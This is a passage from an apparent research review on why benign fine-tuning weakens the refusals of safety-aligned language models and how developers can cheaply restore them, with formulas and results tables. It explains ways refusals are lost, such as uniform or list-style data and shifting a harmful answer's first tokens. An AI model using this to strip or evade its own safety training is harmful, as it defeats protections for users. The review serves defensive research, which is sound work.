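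*g*_user · *g*_align < 0

where *g*_user is the gradient on the user's task and *g*_align is the gradient on safety data. When the dot product is negative, a small step that improves the task makes the safety loss worse. The paper's remedy is to subtract the conflicting part:

*g′*_user = *g*_user − (*g*_user · *g*_align / ‖*g*_align‖²) *g*_align

Suppose a model has two weights, with *g*_align = (2, 0) and *g*_user = (−3, 4). The dot product is −6 and ‖*g*_align‖² is 4, so *g′*_user = (−3, 4) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 4). Training on the task can still change the second weight but no longer moves the first in the direction that weakens refusal.

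Harmless examples can weaken a model's safety if learning them changes its weights in much the same way as learning harmful answers would. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson looked for such examples by comparing ordinary training data with 100 harmful questions and answers. Hsiung and colleagues report that the 100 closest matches in Alpaca were mainly lists, and that fine-tuning on them weakened the safety of Llama 2 7B chat. They then grouped Alpaca's examples by similarity to each other, without using any harmful data, and drew 100 from a group made up of lists. Fine-tuning on these weakened safety even more, so resemblance to harmful answers is not the whole explanation. Hsiung and colleagues suspect that models overfit to very uniform data.

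In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether avoiding conflict would protect a model. They used two published ranking methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and compared them with 100 random ones. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) after they trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with and without extra safety training beforehand.

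| Extra safety training | Random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-conflict data helped in five of the six comparisons, but the rate never fell below 52%. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how much safety a model loses, but that a model can lose safety without it. The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because even the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples may conflict somewhat with safety.

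A conflict can also develop during training. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training may start at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions and then curve towards them, because the task's gradient changes as the weights move. They therefore reject the reasoning that benign training should be almost harmless because a random update would barely affect refusal. In a model with *n* weights, a random update has on average *d*/*n* of its squared length in any fixed set of *d* directions. If refusal depended on 1,000 directions in a model with 7 billion weights, that share would be one part in 7 million.

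They prove that, under certain conditions, the drift into those directions grows at least in proportion to *γt*², where *t* is training time and *γ* measures how strongly the curvature bends the path. The harm to safety depends on the square of the drift, multiplied by the sensitivity *λ*, so it grows at least in proportion to

*λγ*²*t*⁴

Doubling the training time would then multiply the harm by 16. The result covers only early training and assumes that the task's curvature pushes towards the sensitive directions. A bank can't use it to predict whether its own dataset will have this effect. But the result gives a reason to doubt defences that identify the safety directions once, before training, and assume that avoiding them at the start is enough.

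### Alignment in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer another explanation. They argue that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

*P*(*h* | *x*) = *P*(first token | *x*) × *P*(rest of *h* | *x*, first token)

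Suppose these two factors are 0.5 and 0.8 before safety training, which makes the harmful answer 40% likely. Training that cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged reduces that likelihood to 0.08%. The model looks safe, but anything that restores the first factor raises the likelihood back to 40%.

Llama 2 7B chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. Starting its answers with a short apology and refusal cut that rate to 2.1%. In ordinary text, compliance rarely follows a refusal, so a model can learn most of what it needs for refusing from pretraining. Conversely, the aligned models often continued a harmful answer once it was a few tokens long.

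Qi, Panda and colleagues also tested the explanation by protecting the early tokens during fine-tuning. Their method multiplies the training signal at token position *t* by

*wₜ* = 2σ(*βₜ* Δ*ₜ*), where Δ*ₜ* = ln *p*_aligned − ln *p*_new

The two probabilities are the ones that the original aligned model and the model in training assign to the target token. They are equal at the start, so *wₜ* is 1 and training proceeds normally. If training makes a token about 2.7 times as likely, Δ*ₜ* is −1. For the second to fifth tokens, where *βₜ* is 2, the weight then falls to 0.24 and learning slows sharply. For later tokens, where *βₜ* is 0.1, the weight is still 0.95. For the first token, *βₜ* is 0.5.

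The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B chat, which started with an ASR of 1.5%.

| Task | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, early tokens protected | Task score, ordinary | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between early tokens and safety, because the researchers limited how much the early tokens could change and most of the damage disappeared. However, protection lowered accuracy in mathematics by over four points, even though there was little damage to prevent on that task. A 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma lost hardly any safety on any of the three tasks, with or without protection, so shallow alignment does not by itself determine how much safety a model will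 lose.

A model with shallow refusals can still recognise harm deep into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it at different points in an answer, and examined the model's activations there. These activations distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly the deeper the marker was in the answer. The tokens of the answer itself gave a much weaker signal.

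Developers can also train deeper refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Averaged over three models, its staged method suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimisation between token positions 20 and 100. Findings about Llama 2's shallow refusals therefore may not hold for a specialist model built on one with deeper safety training.

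### The routing account

Guo and colleagues argue that a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and that alignment mainly connects those representations to refusals. Benign fine-tuning leaves the representations largely intact but disturbs the connection.

They examined what each layer contributes at the position where the answer begins. Using the model's own output step, they converted that layer's activation into a score for every possible next token. The refusal-compliance margin at layer *l* for prompt *x* is

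*mₗ*(*x*) = (highest score of any refusal token) − (highest score of any compliance token)

A positive margin favours refusal and a negative one favours compliance. Suppose that the scores at the last layer, for one harmful request, are as follows:

| | "Sorry" | "cannot" | "Sure" | "Here" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 14 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 14 − 11 = 3 |
| After fine-tuning | 13 | 11 | 12 | 16 | 13 − 16 = −3 |

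The best refusal score has dropped by only 1, but the best compliance score has risen by 5, so the model now starts with "Here".

Guo and colleagues observed this pattern after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples. The refusal signal survived inside the network, and refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers. But compliance scores rose earlier and went higher, so the average margin of refusal over compliance never became positive.

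To find where the change took place, they copied the activation at one layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one and measured how much of the lost margin returned:

effect = (*m*_patched − *m*_tuned) / (*m*_original − *m*_tuned)

In the example above, a patched margin of 2.8 would give 5.8/6, or about 97%. The real figure for the last layer was 96.9%, which Guo and colleagues take to show that this layer is the dominant cause. But only the output step comes after the last layer, so copying that layer's activation would restore nearly the whole margin wherever the loss began. The SPECTRA paper, which presents a safety method for specialised models, finds that the loss begins in earlier layers.

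The other evidence for a late origin concerns sharpness, which measures how sensitive a behaviour is to small changes in the weights. Guo and colleagues took the gradient *g* of the log-probability of a correct response and averaged the matrix *gg*ᵀ over 100 examples to estimate the Fisher information. The sharpness is its largest eigenvalue, *λ*. Moving the weights a small distance *α* in the most sensitive direction changes the behaviour by about ½*λα*².

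After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, sharpness in one of the last layer's weight matrices rose 11.2 times for safety and 1.2 times for utility (measured on science questions). Taken at face value, these figures mean that refusals had become far more sensitive to further changes in that layer, while scientific knowledge had not.

The contrast may be this large partly because of how sharpness was measured. The correct response for safety is a fixed refusal. The gradient is close to zero when a model is nearly certain to produce that refusal, and it grows as the refusal becomes less likely. Losing refusals for any reason would therefore raise sharpness somewhat. Accuracy on the science questions fell only from 90.9% to 77.4%, so the gradient for those questions would be expected to grow less.

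Guo and colleagues also found that sensitivity was more concentrated for safety than for science, with 49.1% of the measured total in the leading directions compared with 27.1%. Some of this difference may arise because refusals resemble one another, and similar target texts give similar gradients. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) paired the same 200 benign prompts first with helpful answers and then with refusals, and the refusals alone raised a measure of concentration from 0.29 to 0.57. Harmful prompts had a further effect after the researchers controlled for this, so the similar wording of refusals doesn't fully explain the concentration.

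The best evidence for the routing account is that a few safety examples restored refusal. Ten were enough to reduce ASR to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 restored refusal after fine-tuning on 5,000. Most general scores changed little or improved during this repair. The exception was BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, on which one Llama model lost 10.6 points and one Qwen model lost 13.0.

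Guo and colleagues also restored many refusals without any training, by starting each answer with a refusal phrase. In one model this cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. The result adds little support to their inference that the model's safety representations had survived, because the same technique worked almost as well on Qi, Panda and colleagues' raw base models, which had no safety training to preserve.

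### How lightly the test models had been aligned

In Guo and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 256 extra safety examples had an attack success rate of 85.7% after training on only 100 benign examples. The table compares this model with the original and with a version trained further on a safety dataset of about 10,000 examples.

| Extra safety training | ASR before | ASR, all weights trained | ASR with LoRA | MMLU before | MMLU, all weights trained |
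|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| 256 examples | 0.0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| About 10,000 examples | 0.0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1% | 47.2% |

The 256 examples removed every harmful answer from the initial test, but after full fine-tuning this version was less safe than the one with no extra examples. The larger safety dataset gave Llama some protection, but Qwen2.5 7B ended up safest without extra safety training, at an ASR of 63.6%, compared with 72.4% after 256 examples and 67.5% after the larger dataset. An initial ASR of zero is evidently a poor guide to how well a model will withstand fine-tuning.

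All these models were lightly aligned compared with a commercial system given many rounds of safety training. Guo and colleagues used supervised examples for the main comparison and direct preference optimisation for a smaller one. They did not test RLHF or very large models.

The fine-tuning also damaged general ability. The model with 256 extra examples lost 14 points on MMLU after training on just 100 examples. After 5,000 examples, the three Llama versions scored between 27.6% and 30.6%, only a little better than guessing and too low for use in a hospital. With LoRA, 100 examples hardly changed the MMLU scores, and the models kept far more of their refusals, although ASR rose to between 31.2% and 58.8% after 5,000 examples.

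Guo and colleagues' results are good evidence that a few updates can overturn refusals, but they do not predict what careful domain training will do. These tests used Alpaca as training data and some others used Dolly, neither of which is medical or financial material. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on GSM8K with LoRA, its rate of harmful answers rose by less than two points.

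### Evidence that safety is separable

If alignment adds a compact connection, researchers should be able to isolate it in the weights, and Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report doing so in *LSSF*. They start with the difference in weights between an aligned model and a copy trained to comply with harmful requests. This difference contains safety information but also changes that suppress general ability, so they keep only the part that lies along the few directions that dominate the aligned model's activations when it refuses harmful requests. They then add this part to the fine-tuned model.

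On a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to sort questions by topic, the method raised the refusal rate on AdvBench from 4% to 100%, while accuracy went from 63% to 64%. An older method that added the whole difference raised refusals only to 33% and cut accuracy to 25%. Choosing a few directions helped this model, but sorting questions by topic is a narrow skill, so the same directions may still play a part in diagnosis or mathematical reasoning.

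In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the loss landscapes of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after fine-tuning. A loss landscape shows how well a model predicts some text as its weights move away from their current values. They moved the weights in two directions over a 20 × 20 grid and found that the curvature of the two surfaces differed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data.

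Bach and colleagues also measured the loss on individual examples in six models. The correlation between losses before and after fine-tuning ranged from 0.77 to 0.995 on harmful content and from −0.06 to 0.51 on general data. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential regions of the weights without erasing it. Their repair method, which relies on this preserved structure, reduced the share of requests that received harmful answers to 3.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, with comparable performance on the fine-tuning task.

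The correlations offer limited reassurance because they stay the same when every loss changes by the same amount. If three harmful texts had losses of 8, 9 and 10 before fine-tuning and 4, 5 and 6 afterwards, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although the model now assigned all of them much higher probabilities. The stable landscape shows that fine-tuning preserved the relative order of the losses and the shape of the surface, but not that the model still refuses.

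### Evidence that safety and skill share directions

Ponkshe and colleagues found that they could not remove harmfulness from a mixed training update without losing mathematical ability. Their other tests provide more detailed evidence against a separate safety subspace, a set of weight directions that serves safety alone.

In one test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the main directions of the original alignment training, and compared this with keeping an equally large part along random directions. The alignment directions preserved more of both the mathematical skill and the harmfulness than the random ones did. The researchers therefore interpret the alignment directions as ones in which any training has a strong effect.

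Their figures for Llama 2 7B fit this interpretation less well. With half of the alignment directions, the model kept 52% of the rise in harmfulness and about 60% of the gain in mathematics. With random selections from the same set, it kept 21% of the rise and about 50% of the gain. The leading alignment directions thus mattered considerably more for harm than for mathematics. But removing them from the mixed update reduced harmfulness no more than removing random ones did, so a defence could not have exploited the difference.

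Another test compared the main directions of different weight changes, scoring their overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If a safety subspace existed, alignment training and harmful fine-tuning should both have changed it, in opposite ways. But the overlap between these two was not the highest of the three comparisons in any layer of any model. In the models that Ponkshe and colleagues highlight, the strongest overlap was between mathematics and harmful fine-tuning. This is consistent with the claim by CREST's developers, who work on another safety method, that capability and safety are coupled.

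They found similar overlap in the activations. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those from mathematics problems. This can be consistent with the existence of a refusal direction, because the two experiments measure different things. For example, if two long, thin clouds of points lie side by side and stretch in the same direction, a comparison of their main directions finds them almost identical. A small sideways step is still enough to move from one cloud to the other, and the refusal direction may be a step of this kind.

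Ponkshe and colleagues consider their findings compatible with steering. They argue that a direction can control refusal in one model without being a feature that serves only safety and survives further training. They tested only linear subspaces, in open models of up to 7 billion parameters, so safety might still be separable in some more complicated way.

### How refusal can be easy to restore without weights of its own

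A toy model with two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, shows how both sets of findings can be true. Suppose the model refuses harmful requests whenever *w*₁ is above 4, and its skill in mathematics is best when *w*₁ + *w*₂ equals 12. Both refusal and mathematical skill then depend on *w*₁.

| | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Sum | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 6 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| After mathematics training | 3 | 9 | 12 | No |
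| Same, with the change to *w*₁ removed | 6 | 9 | 15 | Yes |
| Same, with a small repair | 5 | 7 | 12 | Yes |

Mathematics training reaches the ideal sum but happens to push *w*₁ too low for refusal. Removing the change to *w*₁ restores refusal but ruins the mathematics, much as in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments. The repair instead raises *w*₁ by 2 and lowers *w*₂ by 2. This restores refusal without reducing skill, because many combinations of weights give the same skill and only some of them also give refusals.

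A real model has billions of weights and far more such combinations. A short round of training on both safety and ordinary examples can search for one, and so can training a separate adapter. This is probably why Mou and colleagues' adapter could add refusals with little loss of skill in two of their three models, while attempts to filter the safety-related part out of a weight change have often failed.

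The same reasoning counts against freezing the weights that refusal depends on before medical training begins. Springer and colleagues cite research in which removing 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety but left its general abilities intact. Ponkshe and colleagues report that the same research found that freezing those weights was not enough to preserve alignment. Other weights can change in ways that override the frozen ones, just as a higher compliance score can outweigh an unchanged refusal score.

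Evidence from inside the models suggests that a developer has a good chance of restoring refusals to a specialist model that has lost them, provided the method takes account of the model's specialist skill. The next round of training may undo the repair or make a steering vector stop working. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked refusal directions while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on ten harmful examples, and found that harmful requests activated the original directions less as training continued. Benign medical training should have a smaller effect, but a hospital that updates its model each year would still need to retest refusals after each update.

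## What full alignment costs a specialised model

The cost of full alignment matters less if a short round of training can restore a specialist model's refusals, because the developer may then not need full alignment. Premise 2 is that full alignment training costs too much for each specialist. Li and colleagues call repeating it for every customised model computationally prohibitive, but they give no figure. Besides computing, the developer needs labelled data, people qualified to produce it, and time to repeat the work when the base model changes. The finished model may also lose accuracy.

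### Labelled data and computing

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), an early model trained with RLHF, relied on about 40 contractors, who wrote model answers for roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked alternative answers for 33,000 more. For the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, instruction tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60. (A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second.) Pretraining the underlying GPT-3 model had taken 3,640, so alignment added less than 2% to the compute used.

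Meta aligned Llama 2 (2023) with 27,540 written examples and more than a million human comparisons between answers. It collected the comparisons in weekly batches because a reward model trained on an older version's answers becomes less reliable as the language model improves. Some of the preference data a firm collects for this year's model will therefore be less useful for next year's.

DeepSeek's more recent figures also show how little computing this stage can take. The company estimated that post-training its 671-billion-parameter V3 model took about 5,000 of the 2.8 million GPU-hours used to train it, or $10,000 at $2 an hour. Training the reasoning model R1 from V3 cost $294,000. Neither figure includes salaries, and most of the R1 money went on reasoning rather than safety.

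Human labour is harder to reduce than computing, particularly in specialised fields. Ji and colleagues recommend expert annotation for legal, medical and financial uses but do not estimate its cost. A doctor writing a safe answer to a question about overdoses has to decide what a nurse may need to know, which takes longer than writing a refusal to a request for malware.

### Why free safety data can be a bad bargain

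A firm could avoid most of the labour by reusing the data that aligned the parent model, but developers rarely publish that data, even when they publish the weights. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) tested two substitutes: public safety data, and data that the aligned model generates before specialisation.

To produce the safety examples, the method prompts the chat model to write safety-related requests and then answer them. It discards requests that are trivial, garbled, repetitive or off-topic. A guard model checks the answers, and the method replaces unsafe ones with safer versions. If there are enough requests that the model originally answered unsafely, they make up half of the final selection, and the other half are requests it already handled well. The safety examples make up 10% of the training data, and the domain examples make up the rest.

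The table shows the results of training on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The harmful rate is the average share of unsafe answers on four safety test sets, and each figure is the mean of three runs.

| Model | Harmful, no safety data | Harmful, with BeaverTails | Harmful, with self-generated data | Accuracy, no safety data | Accuracy, with self-generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.7% | 14.6% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 49.0% |
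| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 31.1% | 0.7% | 61.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 42.8% | 10.9% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.0% | 42.7% | 13.1% | 56.9% | 52.7% |

Adding BeaverTails made all four medical models more harmful than adding nothing. Aegis, another public dataset, made three of them less harmful but made OLMo more harmful. Fang and colleagues blame insufficient checking and narrow coverage. Paramkusham's safety replay failed in a similar way with HH-RLHF, so using free data can make a firm's model less safe than it already was.

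The self-generated data worked much better and needed no annotators. A direct comparison with the original alignment data was possible only for OLMo, because only its developers had published theirs. OLMo's harmful rate, averaged over MedQA and four other tasks, was 0.60% with the original data and 0.50% with the self-generated data. But Mistral lost 4.2 points of medical accuracy, slightly more than chance would easily explain on a test of that size. The evaluation covered harmful answers and task accuracy, so it would have missed a model that had begun to refuse nurses' questions.

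Fang and colleagues explain the substitute's success by splitting its distance from the original data into two parts:

*D*(*C*ₛ ‖ *Ĉ*) = *D*(*D*ₛ ‖ *D̂*) + E[*D*(*μ*ₛ ‖ *P*_θ)]

Here *D*( · ‖ · ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *C*ₛ is the original data and *Ĉ* the substitute. The first term on the right compares the requests in each, *D*ₛ and *D̂*. The second compares the original answers, *μ*ₛ, with those the model gives, *P*_θ, and is small if the model learned its alignment training well. A base model never had that training, so the argument gives no reason to expect its answers to be good safety data.

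The theory is less useful for choosing how much safety data to use. One term in its bound on the loss of safety is proportional to 1/*λ*, where *λ* = *r*/(1 − *r*) and *r* is the safety data's share of the mixture. 1/*λ* is 9 when the share is 10% and 1 when it is 50%. The bound therefore favours a share much larger than 10%, and the finding that 10% was enough rests on the experiments.

### The tax on reasoning

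Training can be cheap in data and computing and still ruin the specialist. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change in reasoning performance as

Δᵣ = *J*ᵣ(*θ*) − *J*ᵣ(*θ*₀)

where *J*ᵣ is performance on reasoning tasks, *θ*₀ is the model before safety training and *θ* is the model after it. If Δᵣ is negative, its size is the safety tax, which is the alignment tax applied to reasoning. The problem is older than reasoning models. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that the remedies they tried left a slight loss.

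In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a much larger loss in s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a Qwen chat model. They trained all its weights for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests, using one of two kinds of response. In the first, DirectRefusal, the model's reasoning is always one sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the second, from the SafeChain dataset, the model reasons at length about the request before responding.

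The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), then the share of 1,000 harmful requests that received harmful answers.

| Version | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
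| s1.1 with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at all three reasoning tests than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered scores by an average of 7 points, compared with 31 for DirectRefusal, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful requests. The computing bill does not reflect this loss in reasoning, because training took only ten minutes on eight GPUs for DirectRefusal and about fifteen for SafeChain.

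DirectRefusal lowered the GPQA accuracy of two other reasoning models by about 15 points each. SafeChain gave less consistent results. It lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy by only one point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. In the LIMO model, accuracy fell by eight points and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang, Hu and colleagues suspect that SafeChain suited the DeepSeek model because its examples came from a larger model in the same family. Training on responses that resemble a model's own should change it less, which could also explain why self-generated safety data has worked.

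### Avoiding most of the tax

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) kept the DirectRefusal data but changed the training method. They compared full training with a LoRA adapter on three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The adapter had a rank of 1, the smallest possible, and altered only the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately. It made the models about as safe as full training did, while their performance in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the original. Performance fell slightly in a few cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's programming.

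This comparison shows that refusal data as crude as DirectRefusal need not destroy reasoning. In most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, full training made changes equivalent to 40 to 100 equally strong directions, far more than refusal seems to need. The adapter allows one direction for each weight matrix. Adapting only 16 of the 48 layers worked almost as well as adapting them all when the 16 came from the middle of the model, but noticeably worse when they came from nearer either end.

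Part of the loss in programming performance came from over-refusal. The standard test software began every answer with a sentence introducing a working program. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence because it forced fully trained models to write code for questions they would often have refused, which made full training look less damaging than it was.

They also analyse a simplified linear model to explain when a small adapter should work. Let *C* be the error of a model that has learned nothing about the original skill. If the adapter's rank is large enough for the safety task, the added error on the original skill is at most about

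*C* × Δ / *d*

where Δ is the amount by which the adapter's rank exceeds what safety needs, and *d* is the intrinsic dimension of the original skill. This dimension measures how evenly a skill spreads over different directions in the weights. It is the sum of the squared strengths of all the directions, divided by the square of the largest. Ten equally strong directions give *d* = 10, while strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give 11/9, or about 1.2.

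If the rank is too large by one, the bound is under 1% of *C* for a skill with *d* = 118.5, the highest value in the numerical experiments, but 83% of *C* for a skill with *d* = 1.2. Only a broad skill can therefore tolerate a slightly oversized adapter.

The analysis assumes that the inputs that matter for safety are orthogonal to those that matter for the original skill. Ponkshe and colleagues found substantial overlap between the two in real models' activations, so the analysis leaves out much of the interference that would worry a developer. It does predict one failure that Xue and Mirzasoleiman observed. When they applied LoRA safety training to a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model and tested how well it followed instructions, the adapter no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and skill.

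They attribute this to instruction following being a simpler skill than reasoning, but the model was also far smaller than the other three. Mou and colleagues' safety adapter worked well on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, so the lack of reasoning training can't explain the result on its own. In a specialised model, a narrow skill such as classifying financial news might be easier to damage than mathematical reasoning, but neither experiment tested this.

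Researchers in 2026 have concentrated on better data and training objectives. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the weights most important to reasoning during safety training. It also cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off. Brevity alone cannot explain this, because DirectRefusal has about the shortest reasoning possible and had the largest safety tax. The 50 examples that Yong and Bach used to make s1.1 safer without reducing its ability contained actual reasoning about safety.

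*SAVeR²* replaces most imitation of fixed answers with reinforcement learning. The model first learns from examples how to reason about safety. The developer then selects training requests of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for responses that pass automatic checks. Huang, Hu and colleagues tested only imitation and caution that their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. For a small firm, *SAVeR²* brings back some of the complexity that made full alignment unattractive.

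### Repairing a specialist with one example

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to premise 2. It repairs fine-tuned models by training them for ten more epochs on a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant briefly refuses.

They chose the example from 256 harmful requests with refusals written by Llama 2 chat. Their selection method looks for training data that minimises

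E_harm[*D*(*π*₀ ‖ *π*_new)] + E_task[*D*(*π*_tuned ‖ *π*_new)]

plus a small penalty for using more examples. In this formula, *π*₀ is the original aligned model, *π*_tuned is the specialist and *π*_new is the repaired version. The first term asks the repaired model to respond to harmful requests as the aligned parent did. The second asks it to handle domain tasks as the specialist does. The target for safety is the parent's own behaviour, so the method aims at recovery from the start.

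The table shows the results after ordinary training on GSM8K, with no harmful examples in the data. Attack success rates (ASR) are measured on the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues compiled, with a trained classifier judging the responses.

| Model | ASR: parent | ASR: after GSM8K | ASR: repaired | Accuracy: parent | Accuracy: after GSM8K | Accuracy: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
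| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 29.4% | 16.4% | 28.5% | 51.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 70.6% | 80.9% | 80.7% |

All three repaired models were slightly safer than their parent models, and none lost more than 0.3 points of mathematical accuracy. The same held for models trained on database queries and on conversation summaries. Training on summaries had reduced safety the most, raising Llama's attack success rate to 30.9%, and the repair brought it back to zero.

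Repairing Llama 2 7B chat after it was trained to write database queries took 0.02 GPU-hours, a little over a minute. The attack success rate fell from 15.4% to zero, the task score stayed at 99.4, and the MMLU score fell by 0.02 points. Only one of the seven other methods compared reached zero, and it took 2.45 GPU-hours. The repair also worked on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which required at least ten examples.

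The choice of refusal example affects how well the repair works. In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues first trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, which raised its ASR to 95.2%. A general refusal reduced the ASR to zero, while a refusal to give tailored financial advice left it at 15.2% and a refusal to write malware left it at 16.4%. A bank that picked a financial example because it seemed relevant could therefore get a worse repair. Using more examples made the model only slightly safer and began to lower task performance.

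### Why one example might be enough

Zhang and colleagues argue that different refusals push a model's weights in nearly the same direction, so one can stand in for many. They break the gradient of the safety loss into separate directions with strengths *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, and measure the share of the total in the top *k*:

CER(*k*) = (*σ*₁² + … + *σₖ*²) / (sum of all the *σᵢ*²)

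In Llama 3.1 8B, each weight matrix allows thousands of directions, but the top 20 account for 92%. The leading directions for a single general refusal also overlap strongly with those for all 256, scoring between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap.

Some of the concentration is automatic, because in any one weight matrix a single example's gradient is a sum of terms, one for each token, and each term contributes at most one direction. An example with 50 tokens can't produce more than 50 directions, whatever its content. The overlap between the directions from one refusal and those from many is better evidence, although refusals also share much of their wording.

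Under assumptions about the shape of the loss, the number of training steps a repair needs grows with the number of directions that matter for safety and does not depend on the total number of weights. Consistent with this, the repair converged within ten epochs for Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It is therefore plausible that larger models also need few epochs, though the largest open-weight models are about 40 times the size of the largest one tested.

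### An independent test

Li and colleagues compared the one-example repair with TRACE, their reusable safety patch. The repair took about 15 seconds per model, which supports the claim that it needs little compute, but it restored much less safety than Zhang and colleagues had found. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received safe responses after different kinds of harmful training.

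| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B: before repair | Llama 3.1 8B: repaired | Qwen3.5 9B: before repair | Qwen3.5 9B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 18% | 100% | 3% | 36% |
| 500 harmful examples | 10% | 67% | 5% | 53% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 11% | 13% | 2% | 2% |
| GSM8K mixed with harmful examples | 12% | 33% | 1% | 40% |

Zhang and colleagues had reported that one example fully restored Llama's safety, even after training on 1,000 harmful examples. The two teams used different harmful datasets, test requests and judges, and Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but the gap between their results is still too large to ignore. A service that lets strangers upload training data shouldn't rely on a single refusal example to restore the model's safety.

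A hospital that trains on its own clean data has an easier problem. Li and colleagues measured task performance after purely benign training, but not safety. On summaries, database queries and mathematics, the repair changed accuracy by about one point in five of six cases. In the sixth, Llama's accuracy on database queries fell from 81% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues saw no loss on that task, but they scored queries by word overlap, while Li and colleagues compared their structure. A query can share nearly all its words with the correct one and still differ in structure. Whatever caused the drop, a developer needs to test the repaired model on the tasks it will perform.

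Other experiments, using different methods and tests, also found that little safety data was needed to repair or prevent the damage from benign fine-tuning, which makes the finding more credible. Guo and colleagues never needed more than 50 safety examples, and Fang and colleagues prevented most of the loss by mixing in self-generated data.

### A worked comparison

Consider a firm with one medical specialist of 8 billion parameters, built on an aligned chat model. It could run full alignment training, repair the model with one general refusal, or add 250 examples written by doctors to that repair. Published figures supply the amount of labelling and the repair's training time. The prices and working hours are assumptions:

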